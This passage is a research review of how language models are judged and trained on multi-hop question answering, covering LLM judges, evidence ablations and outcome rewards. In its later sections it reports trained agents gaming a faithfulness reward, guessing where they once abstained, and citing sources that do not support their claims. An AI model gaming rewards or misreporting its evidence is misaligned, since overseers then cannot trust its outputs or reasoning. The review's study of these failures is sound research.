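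Han and colleagues also warn against using correlation to choose a judge. In their hypothetical example, a judge always scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores rise and fall with the human scores, giving a correlation of 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

### Lists and counts

Questions with several answers cause particular trouble. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoQA*, used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to judge answers about property in Chinese cities. One question asked which housing developments met certain conditions. The candidate answer named the right three in reverse order, and the judge marked it wrong. Another asked how many shopping centres were near a certain address. The reference answer was 18, but the judge accepted a candidate answer that listed shopping centres without giving a number.

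Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact match is more reliable than the judge for their dataset. But they don't report how often the judge made these mistakes, and its overall scores were within 0.31 points of exact match for all four models tested. Since one kind of mistake lowers the score and the other raises it, the overall scores could be close even if both kinds were common.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, got better results from the same judge by moving part of the task to software. The software splits both lists into items and pairs each candidate item with the reference item that shares the most words, using each item only once. The judge then grades one pair at a time, and any unpaired candidate item counts as wrong. The order of the items affects the result only if the question requires a particular order.

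People checked 3,313 items and agreed with the judge on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.79. The pairing was right 99.7% of the time. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran judged whole lists at once, their results matched human grades poorly. This suggests that much of the trouble in *ReCoQA* came from the procedure rather than the model's ability to compare answers. Software could catch the counting error too, by checking that the answer to a "how many" question contains a number.

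The judge was only modestly better than a good string rule. A rule that accepted any pair with enough words in common agreed with people on 89.3% of the items, 3.5 percentage points less than the judge.

### Judges, classifiers and string rules compared

Li and colleagues also built an alternative to a judge, a small statistical classifier that takes little compute. It predicts the question's type and which of the seven rules applies, then combines these predictions with the words in the question and answers and their overlap to decide whether an answer is correct. This lets it accept "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and reject "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021", although both pairs have a token F1 of 0.5.

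The costs in this table are from 2024, for 10,000 answers:

| Method | Time and cost | Same verdict every time? | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 seconds, free | Yes | Rejects rewordings and extra detail |
| *PEDANTS* classifier | 1 minute, free | Yes | Misses synonyms such as "chilly" for "cold", and dates in other formats |
| RoBERTa, a larger trained classifier | 5 minutes on a graphics processor | Yes, if nobody retrains it | Accepts related but different words, such as "left" for "right" |
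| GPT-4 as judge | 140 minutes, $120 | Not guaranteed | Accepts vaguer dates and places, such as "2018" for "March 25, 2018" |

The RoBERTa errors matter most for multi-hop questions, where a wrong answer is often closely related to the right one. GPT-4 was the most accurate overall, but Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, did badly on short answers. It gave low marks to "four" when the question asked how many albums a band had recorded and the reference answer was "four albums".

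Judges have since become cheaper to run. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that a judge with 4 billion parameters ranked one model's answers almost exactly as their 120-billion-parameter judge did, with a correlation of 0.97. They also ran the larger judge five times on answers from three models. It gave 86–90% of the answers the same score every time, and a model's overall score varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

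Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges when it graded the same pairs of responses again, but it had the strongest bias towards one position.

The choice of judge can also affect whether a small improvement is statistically significant. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a model to predict when revising an answer would help. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote the answers, using this predictor improved accuracy by 0.12–0.19 points in three set-ups, and all three gains were statistically significant. When a second judge graded the same answers, only one of the gains was still significant.

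For most experiments, it makes sense to accept any answer that exactly matches an entry in a good alias list and send only the rest to a language model judge. This saves money and limits the judge's influence to the answers in doubt, but it won't catch the rare wrong answers that exact match accepts.

### A test that would settle the dispute

Researchers could largely settle whether a language model can judge the answers by having people grade the ones on which automatic methods disagree. They would run exact match, a classifier and several language-model judges on the same responses, then have two people independently grade each disputed answer. The graders would see the question, passages and reference answer, but not which model wrote the response or how the software had graded it. They would also grade a random sample of the undisputed answers, because all the methods can make the same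 mistake.

Parts of this design already exist. *AMA-Bench* (2026) had at least two people label each of 300 answers and found its judge 92.7% accurate. But with only 300 answers, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, too wide to separate judges that differ by one or two points. Separating them would take several thousand answers.

Researchers should publish both human labels with each answer and reference, even after a third person has settled the disagreements. Suppose a system fails exact match on 20% of questions, and two careful graders disagree about 12% of those failures, the rate of disagreement in *PEDANTS*. Then the graders disagree about 2.4% of all the system's answers, so its error rate is better stated as a range than as a single number.

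## How much error remains under controlled conditions and in stronger models

A reliable grader can establish how many answers are wrong, but not why. One way to find out is to keep the question, the model and the scoring rule the same and change only the evidence. Xia tested each question in four conditions:

- No evidence: the model sees only the question, so its score shows what it can answer from memory or by guessing.
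- Full context: the model sees all the passages, gold ones and distractors together. Search can't fail, but the model has to find the right passages.
- Retrieved evidence: software searches those same passages for chunks that share words with the question, and the model sees the top three.
- Oracle evidence: the model sees only the gold passages.

For the invented question about where the Varnholm Library's architect died, the oracle condition would supply both the passage that names Marta Lindqvist as the architect and the one that gives her place of death. A search for matching words could easily miss the second passage because it doesn't mention the library.

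Xia ran the test on five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. These are the token F1 scores, after software had evened out differences such as capital letters and accents:

| Dataset and model | No evidence | Retrieved | Full context | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.241 | 0.590 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.301 | 0.558 | 0.689 | 0.795 |
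| HotpotQA, Gemma3-12B | 0.291 | 0.561 | 0.668 | 0.791 |
| HotpotQA, Llama3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.552 | 0.649 | 0.761 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.352 | 0.592 | 0.744 | 0.830 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.186 | 0.378 | 0.549 | 0.774 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.274 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.735 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Gemma3-12B | 0.314 | 0.395 | 0.537 | 0.783 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.361 | 0.472 | 0.725 |
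| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.278 | 0.409 | 0.625 | 0.799 |

The differences between columns roughly separate the causes of error. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.226 below perfect when given only the gold passages. Adding the distractors lowered the score by another 0.225, and replacing the full set of passages with the search results lowered it by 0.171 more. On HotpotQA, the same three losses were 0.233, 0.034 and 0.143, so the distractors did much less harm there.

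In the oracle condition, the remaining F1 error is 0.17–0.24 on HotpotQA and 0.20–0.28 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. None of this error comes from search, but not all of it comes from poor reading and reasoning. Correct answers lose F1 points when they are too wordy, and some of the questions are probably faulty, since Chu and colleagues' screeners rejected 17% of their HotpotQA sample and 7% of their 2WikiMultiHopQA sample.

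Xia's search was also weak. When Xia retested three models with better search methods and 16 chunks instead of three, the gap between retrieved evidence and full context shrank by about a third to three-fifths.

### How much of the benefit a model recovers

To compare models that know different amounts to begin with, Xia calculates the share of the possible benefit that a model gets from its passages:

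recovered share = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S_no is the score without evidence, S_oracle is the score with only the gold passages, and S_c is the score in the condition being tested, either full context or retrieved evidence.

In Xia's example, two systems both score 0.60 with passages, but the first scores 0.10 without them and the second 0.50. If both score 0.80 with the gold passages, the first has recovered (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 71% of the benefit, and the second (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50), or 33%. The gap to the oracle score is 0.20 for both, so it doesn't show this difference.

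The ratio is meaningless when the gold passages don't raise the score, because its denominator is then zero or negative. For example, on some of HotpotQA's comparison questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.742 without evidence, 0.703 with the gold passages and 0.825 with retrieved ones. The formula gives about −2.1, although the retrieved passages helped. A denominator barely above zero is nearly as bad, because tiny differences in the scores can then change the ratio greatly.

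Xia therefore sorts the questions into groups, drops the groups where the gold passages don't help, and averages the ratio over the rest. For the three main models, this removed 9 or 10 of HotpotQA's 38 groups. In the remaining groups, the five models recovered 72–91% of the benefit with full context and 54–64% with retrieved evidence. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they recovered 37–61% with full context and 22–38% with retrieved evidence.

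The ratio can also exceed 1, because the gold passages aren't always the best input. On a set of synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.903 with the gold passages and 0.975 with retrieved chunks, which sometimes include useful neighbouring text.

Xia's results on longer synthetic texts look suspicious. With full context, Qwen2.5-14B recovered nearly all of the benefit at 4,000 tokens, 60% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 16% at 32,000. Multiplying each of the last three shares by its text length gives about 5,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the model found almost nothing outside the last fifth of the text. Two other models had nearly the same shares at the two longest lengths. These results would be expected if the software had passed only about the last 5,000 tokens to the models. Xia reports setting the limit to 32,768 tokens, so this remains a guess, but the figures are weak evidence about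 how well the models read.

### Labels for what went wrong

The models also had to cite the passages they used. Xia's software compared the citations with the gold passages and gave each failure a label:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Localisation | The answer is wrong and the model cited almost none of the gold passages |
| Selection | The model cited some gold passages but missed one it needed or added distractors |
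| Integration | The citations were largely right but the answer was wrong |
| Answer conversion | The cited passages support the right answer, but the model gave the wrong value, name or form |
| Parsing | The software could not read the response |

These percentages are for 200 HotpotQA questions. An answer counted as a success only if its citations were also right, so the success rates are lower than the F1 scores suggest.

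| Model and condition | Localisation | Selection | Integration | Conversion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, full context | 1.5 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 11.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, retrieved | 23.0 | 2.5 | 23.5 | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, full context | 0.5 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, retrieved | 22.5 | 3.5 | 27.0 | 4.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, full context | 0.5 | 8.5 | 31.5 | 3.5 | 56.0 |
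| Gemma3-12B, retrieved | 26.0 | 2.5 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 44.5 |

Parsing failures were zero in all six rows. Localisation failures rose from 0.5–1.5% with full context to 22.5–26.0% with retrieved evidence. A model can't cite a passage it never received, so the search probably caused most of the increase. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rate rose from 1.2–10.4% to 40.6–44.0%.

The integration column is the largest in most rows, but this doesn't establish that these models mainly fail at joining facts, because the rules for integration and answer conversion overlap. Both cover a wrong answer with good citations. Xia and a second annotator labelled 300 failures by hand, without seeing the software's labels, and the software matched their final labels on only 154. The software labelled 74 of the failures as integration and 81 as answer conversion, while the annotators labelled 16 as integration and 110 as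 answer conversion.

The totals for localisation were much closer, at 74 for the software and 81 for the people. The labels are therefore reasonable evidence about the search, but poor evidence about how the models used the passages.

### Longer reasoning and extra hops

Yadav and colleagues studied six models that, unlike any of Xia's, reasoned at length before answering: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The study dates from August 2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but its way of describing errors is still useful.

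Yadav and colleagues counted a hop each time a model drew on a new document, then compared the total with the number of hops the question needed. This gave seven categories, which the Varnholm question illustrates here. It needs two hops. Passage A names the architect, passage B gives her place of death, and passage C is about Oskar Brandt, the builder.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Lindqvist designed the library (A), and she died in Gothenburg (B) |
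| Right number, some wrong | Lindqvist designed the library (A), and Brandt died in Bergen (C) |
| Too few, all correct | Lindqvist designed the library (A) |
| Too few, some wrong | Brandt died in Bergen (C) |
| Extra hops at the end | The model uses A and B, then looks up Brandt as well (C) |
| Extra hops early on | The model starts with Brandt (C), then uses A and B |
| Question misread | The model looks for the city where the library stands |

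Extra hops were the most common fault in every dataset. Early extra hops accompanied wrong answers more often than late ones did, which makes sense because a model that has already completed the chain can add unnecessary steps without losing the answer.

On four-hop questions, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 73% of the smallest Qwen model's had early extra hops. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got every hop right on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The four-hop percentages match 5, 8 and 1 out of 11, so each model may have answered only about 11 such questions.

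Larger models made fewer mistakes on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but size helped less on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Yadav and colleagues also marked traces as "overthinking" when the model included irrelevant details or kept rechecking the same fact. The overthinking rates on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue were 22.1% and 36.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 27.9% and 53.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

They conclude that overthinking causes wrong answers, and that it almost always does so on the two easier datasets. That can't be right for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they found overthinking in 19–41% of the answers, depending on the model, yet report nearly perfect accuracy. Most of that overthinking must have been harmless. On MuSiQue, overthinking and errors often occurred together, but a hard question could cause both.

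The study is also inconsistent about right answers from flawed traces. It reports that correct answers come almost exclusively from traces with the right hops, but also that DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy on MuSiQue and a much lower share of fully correct traces. The additional right answers must have come from flawed traces. Many of those flaws may have been minor, since a trace with one unnecessary hop counts as flawed even if it contains the whole chain.

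Longer reasoning seems to remove many of the easier errors. Xia's models scored 0.73–0.80 on 2WikiMultiHopQA when given only the gold passages, while Yadav and colleagues' reasoning models answered nearly every question correctly even with distractors present. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Yadav and colleagues accepted correct paraphrases and dropped questions whose passages lacked the answer. Reasoning helped less on MuSiQue, where the smaller models still did badly.

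### Leading models with a document in front of them

When Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 every article it needed, it still got 14% of the questions wrong, but they used only 50 questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 commercial models on a larger scale in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The scores are from December 2025, so the models are now a year old.

Two of the tests are relevant here. In Grounding, the model must use only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens to fulfil a request, such as summarising the medical complications in a study. A response passes if it properly addresses the request and the document supports every claim in it. In Search, all models use the same search engine to answer short factual questions, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came first.

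The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last column is what remains after subtracting the correct and unattempted answers.

| Model | Grounding: passed | Search: correct | Search: not attempted | Search: wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
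| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 7.3 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 31.7 |

Search can't cause a failure on Grounding, because the document is already in the input. The cause must be how the model read the document, what it added from memory, or how it wrote the response. One unsupported sentence is enough to fail a long response, even if the sentence is true, so a 30% failure rate is not comparable with 30% wrong answers to short questions. The test also leaves out maths and logical reasoning, so it doesn't cover most of the multi-hop errors discussed above.

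Newer models and longer reasoning did not reliably help on Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower than its predecessor, and the reasoning model o3 scored lower than GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning. On Search, o3 scored higher than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor. That gain probably came from better searching, recall or combining of facts, since Gemini 3 Pro was no better at sticking to a document.

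The judges are a bigger problem. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, graded the Grounding responses, and Cheng and colleagues compared them with people on 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected although people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 252 | 68 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 245 | 75 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 115 | 69 |

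People accepted more than half of the responses that each judge rejected. The leaderboard averages the two judges, which would give a score of 70% on this sample, compared with 79% from people. Of the 68 responses that people rejected, one judge accepted 35 and the other accepted 22. If the judges make similar errors on the full test, the leading models added unsupported claims less often than their scores suggest, and small differences between models' scores mean little.

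When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of the test, the top score was 83.6%. The new version uses the same requests and documents but different judges and judging instructions, so the two sets of scores can't be compared to show that models got worse over time.

Errors on Search are harder to attribute because the score combines several kinds of failure. A model that names the wrong film may have missed the right page, misread a list of films on it, or compared the dates wrongly. Memory also affects the score. Cheng and colleagues removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, but a stronger model may still get some of the rest right from memory.

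### Assistants that the public uses

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their association, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), ran the study with the BBC. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of 2,709 responses, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

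That figure is much higher than the rate of factual errors. The journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of responses, with accuracy in 20% and with missing context in 14%. Sourcing problems include links that don't support the claim and answers with no links at all. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its responses, at least three times the rate of any other assistant. But all four had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18–22%, so bad citations were evidently not a good sign of wrong facts.

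The EBU distinguishes accuracy errors in which the assistant misrepresented an up-to-date source from those in which the source was out of date. It gives examples of both but doesn't count them. Gemini, for instance, claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking, so this was a reading error. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The search supplied an old page, and the model didn't account for its date.

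Other cases don't fit neatly into either description. When asked in May 2025 who the pope was, Copilot said it was Francis and added that he had died on 21 April. Its response included the fact that ruled out its answer, so the error could have come from memory or from a failure to infer that Francis was no longer pope.

Direct quotations are a slightly better test of reading, because the assistant should only have to copy them. Of the 1,053 responses that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In one, Perplexity changed a union leader's words about "savage pay cuts", although the cited BBC article had the right wording. But the 12% also includes quotations that the assistants seem to have invented rather than misread in a source.

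The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its responses with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but a change of that size could be due to chance, given 362 responses in one round and 237 in the other. The EBU (2025) announced it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results.

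A more recent test had better results on a narrower task. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, based 30 questions on propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot could pass by finding a good article, recalling the facts from training or rejecting the question's premise, so the test can't isolate how well it reads a passage.

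To separate reading errors from search errors in a deployed assistant, auditors would need to save the pages it opened for each question. If the right answer is not on those pages, the search failed. If the answer is there, auditors could give the same pages to the same model in a new prompt and see whether the error recurs. Outside auditors usually see only the answer and its links, so the companies that run the assistants are in a much better position to do this.

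## Whether training on the final answer alone weakens the use of evidence

Some of the errors models make when given the right passages may come from training. Developers often train a search agent by letting it search and reason freely, then rewarding it only if its final answer is right. Critics of this outcome reward argue that it teaches a model to give right answers without teaching it to take them from the passages.

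### One reward for the whole attempt

Search-R1, Jin and colleagues' agent, is the standard example. It is trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each question, it goes through its usual loop of thoughts, queries and passages until it submits an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reward is higher than expected, the training algorithm makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely. If the reward is lower than expected, the algorithm makes it all less likely. The algorithm leaves the retrieved passages out of this update because the model didn't write them.

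One common algorithm estimates the expected reward by having the model attempt the same question several times and taking the average. Suppose it makes four attempts at the invented question about the city where the Varnholm Library's architect died, and the dataset lists no other name for Gothenburg:

| What the model does | Submitted answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Marta Lindqvist and her place of death in the passages | Gothenburg | 1 | +0.5 |
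| Ignores the passages and guesses a Swedish city | Gothenburg | 1 | +0.5 |
| Finds both facts and uses the city's Swedish name | Göteborg | 0 | −0.5 |
| Confuses the architect with the builder | Bergen | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on the final answer alone reinforces a lucky guess as much as a correct answer based on the passages. It also makes an attempt that ends in a wrong answer less likely as a whole, including any steps in which the model read the passages correctly.

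When the answer is a city, though, most guesses are wrong, so over thousands of questions a model that uses its passages gets more reward than one that guesses. The incentive to use the passages is weak mainly where a model can often be right without them, because it has memorized the answer or has few options to choose from.

### Reasoning that skips the passages

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured three links in the attempts of trained search agents. Two of the measures use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another.

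| Link | The link is faithful if | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows from the thought before it | An entailment model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge |
| Evidence to thought | The next thought draws on the passages that just arrived | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge |
| Thought to answer | The last thought supports the answer | A check that the answer's words appear in the last thought, and an entailment model |

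On HotpotQA, Search-R1 scored 0.817 on the first link and 0.564 on the second, both with the judge, and 0.774 on the third with the word check. The second score means that in about 44% of cases, the judge decided that the thought after a search did not properly use the results. For example, one question asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned a passage about the banker Walter Sachs, the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband, and later answered "partner", which was her son's position at Goldman Sachs.

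The score of 0.564 doesn't show that outcome rewards weakened this link, because all the agents in the comparison had already been trained with them. The measure is also loose, because the judge is told to check only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". A thought that discusses a passage but misreads it could pass.

A comparison of two versions of Search-R1 on Natural Questions shows that we can infer little about the written reasoning from the answer score. The second version also earned a reward for following the required layout.

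| Reward in training | Exact match | Evidence to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.480 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Exact match and layout | 0.488 | 0.241 | 0.032 |

The second version probably used its passages even when it wrote nothing about them. A model that had similar training without a search engine scored only 0.297, so the second version must have got many of its answers from the passages. When Zhou and colleagues read its attempts, they found that it often went from one set of passages straight to the next query without writing anything about them. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer, so its last thought was a plan for another search and didn't contain the answer.

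### Before and after training

To find out whether outcome rewards weaken a model's use of evidence, researchers have to test the same model before and after training with those rewards. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) did this in *MedAgent-R1* with a medical agent that has to cite a retrieved source for each claim. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on good examples, then trained it with an outcome reward. The second stage raised its average accuracy on four medical tests from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or whose citation didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

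The paper illustrates the danger with an agent that recommends the right heart drug but claims it reduces cardiac events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who trusted the explanation might monitor the patient less closely.

This is the best evidence that outcome rewards do harm, though the set-up makes a large effect more likely. The examples in the first stage had passed a check for faithful citations, so the model had just learned to cite faithfully and could lose that habit. The tests also use questions with a few fixed options, where answering from memory works well.

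In November 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that the training used for Search-R1 also made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to abstain when the passages containing the answer were missing. They took a Wikipedia collection, removed the passages that answered the questions, and told the model that it could abstain. Before training, it abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

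The reward explains why. If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* on average and abstaining earns nothing, so any guess is worth making. Suppose a wrong answer instead costs λ:

average reward for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × λ

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). A guess is worth making if its chance of being right is more than 9% when λ = 0.1, or more than 50% when λ = 1.

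The lost abstentions were less useful than they appear. Every model in the study abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the untrained model must also have declined many questions that could be answered from the collection. On seven ordinary datasets, the same training made the model guess where it had previously declined to answer. Some of the guesses were right, so the share of all questions answered correctly rose from 28.8% to 36.5%, but accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell from 41.1% to 37.2%.

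### What trained agents do with the evidence they find

Yang and colleagues got a more direct view of how agents use evidence when they added copies of a false claim to the collection. These percentages are for questions the model answered correctly before the copies were added. "Trained" means trained with the exact-match reward.

| | 1 copy, untrained | 1 copy, trained | 8 copies, untrained | 8 copies, trained |
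|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the true source | 52.6 | 72.0 | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| Adopted the false claim after finding the source | 39.2 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Adopted the false claim after missing the source | 52.2 | 56.8 | 69.7 | 81.9 |

Training made the model better at finding the source but had no consistent effect on how well it weighed the source after finding it. The trained model did better with one copy, clearly worse with three (42.5% against 31.4%), and slightly worse with eight. When the model missed the source, training made it more likely to repeat the false claim, as expected of a model that no longer abstains.

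These results suggest that reading isn't the main fault, at least for agents that do their own searching. With eight false copies in the collection, the trained agent's rates imply that about 84% of the false claims it adopted came from attempts in which it never retrieved the source, so better reading couldn't have corrected those answers. Search-R1 also searched less when the false copies were present, averaging 1.89 searches per question, compared with 2.49 in the clean collection.

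The experiment exaggerates the importance of search because the copies were meant to crowd out the source. Even when the agent has the source, it adopts a false claim in a third of cases, so it still has a problem using evidence.

Another test used source passages edited to give different answers. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 7.9% of the questions in one test set and 10.2% in the other, while Search-R1 gave it to 15.0% and 19.3%. Some of this gain comes from better searching and fewer refusals, and the two models had different prompts. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that outcome rewards teach a model to disregard evidence.

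### Rewarding the steps as well

The obvious remedy is to reward the use of evidence directly. VERITAS, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds two small terms to Search-R1's reward:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × evidence-to-thought score + 0.02 × thought-to-answer score

Calling Claude for every thought was too slow and expensive, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments. Adding only the evidence-to-thought term raised average exact match over seven datasets from 0.431 to 0.447, and the average evidence-to-thought score from 0.608 to 0.697. Using both terms gave almost the same results.

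They conclude that more faithful reasoning produces more accurate answers, but the results for individual datasets don't fit that conclusion well. On Natural Questions, the evidence-to-thought score rose from 0.762 to 0.933, while exact match rose by only 0.004. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score barely moved, from 0.349 to 0.354, yet exact match rose by 0.042. The model that measured the improvements in faithfulness also supplied the reward, so the agent may partly have learned that model's preferences.

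Chen and colleagues rewarded their medical agent for a right answer only if every claim in its explanation was supported by the source it cited. This cut the share of unsupported claims to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than with the outcome reward alone. They also had to penalise extra searches, because the agent could otherwise cite so many passages for each claim that one was bound to support it.

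*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's memory from the retrieved evidence. For each search query, the model also writes down what it remembers, without seeing the rest of the attempt. It then receives this recollection and the passages under separate labels, and has to state which source it used. It earns an extra reward if its answer agrees with that source. A model judge found fabricated evidence in about 4% of SOAR's attempts, compared with 16.0% for Search-R1, and average exact match for a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.372 to 0.414. But an answer that agrees with the named source may not have come from it, since the model could answer from memory and name the passages whenever they agreed.

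Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, avoid asking the model or a judge. After each search, their method (CIPO) takes the thought and query that the model wrote next and calculates how likely they were with the new passages visible and with attention to those passages blocked:

score = (log-probability with passages visible − log-probability with passages hidden) / number of tokens

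If the model writes "She died in Gothenburg" after reading Lindqvist's biography, hiding the biography should make that sentence much less likely, so the score is high. If the model would have written the sentence anyway, the score is near zero. The score measures whether the passages influenced the step, not whether the model read them correctly. A model that took "Bergen" from the sentence about the builder would also score well, so CIPO still rewards a correct final answer.

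One result casts doubt on how much rewarding lucky guesses matters. EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues' training method, normally gives a right answer only a quarter of the credit if the agent never retrieved the source. When they restored full credit, the agent adopted the false claim in 31.1% of cases with eight copies, compared with 32.4% in the matching run with the discount. The examples of persistent searching used before reinforcement learning mattered far more, because a model can't earn a reward for careful searching if it never tries it. An agent trained with the penalty for wrong answers but without those examples adopted the false claim 69.4% of the time.

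### Training on paired changes

Chu and colleagues teach the links without reinforcement learning. Their method, E-CLOSURE, starts from a question with a sound response and changes either a passage or the question. In their example about the novelist Ada, the versions look like this:

| Version | Question asks for | Passage gives her birthplace as | Trace concludes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
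| Original | Country of birth | Paris, France | The country is France | France |
| Edited evidence | Country of birth | Berlin, Germany | The country is Germany | Germany |
| Edited question | City of birth | Paris, France | The city is Paris | Paris |

The model learns to write each response for its own question and passages, as in ordinary fine-tuning. It also practises three kinds of comparison:

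- **Evidence to step:** With the original passage, "Ada was born in Paris, France" must be likelier than "Ada was born in Berlin, Germany". With the edited passage, the order must reverse.
- **Question to trace:** The trace that ends with France must be likelier when the question asks for a country, and the one that ends with Paris when it asks for a city.
- **Trace to answer:** "France" must be the likelier answer after the original trace, and "Germany" after the edited one.

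The right option's average log-probability per token must be at least 0.5 higher than the other option's, a margin that makes each of its tokens about 1.65 times as likely on average. Every comparison is run both ways, with each option correct once, so a model that always favours "France" fails half of them.

These are average percentages over three datasets and three models. The last column covers responses that are locally sound but globally insufficient.

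| Training | Right answers | Traces that are locally sound and globally sufficient | Local-global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 70.0 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.8 | 81.9 | 10.7 |
| E-CLOSURE | 92.8 | 89.0 | 6.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the gap, even though it used complete responses with good reasoning, so training on the final answer alone can't be the only cause of such failures. Part of the increase occurred because the gap includes only traces whose steps are all sound, and fine-tuning produced many more of these. On MuSiQue, the proportion of sound traces from Qwen3-8B rose from 43.1% to 81.3%. But the proportion that were globally sufficient fell from 71.8% to 62.5%, so the larger gap also reflects a real decline in sufficiency.

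E-CLOSURE removed most of that increase, but the gap stayed slightly larger than in the untrained models. GPT-5.6 Sol built the training examples and graded the results, though people checked samples of each.

The trace-to-answer comparison keeps the original passages in the input, so the model learns to answer "Germany" after a trace that contradicts them. In tests after training, the model preferred the answer that matched the trace in every pair. This preference prevents the model from reasoning correctly and then giving a different answer, but it also makes a mistake in the trace more likely to reach the answer.

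### When the reward changes only the writing

A model rewarded for its written reasoning may learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing how it chooses answers. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this when they rewarded the evidence-to-thought link from the start of training. The link's average score was 0.766 instead of 0.697, but exact match was 0.433 instead of 0.447. They concluded that the model had learned to game the measure, and they now add the reward only after the model has been through the training questions once.

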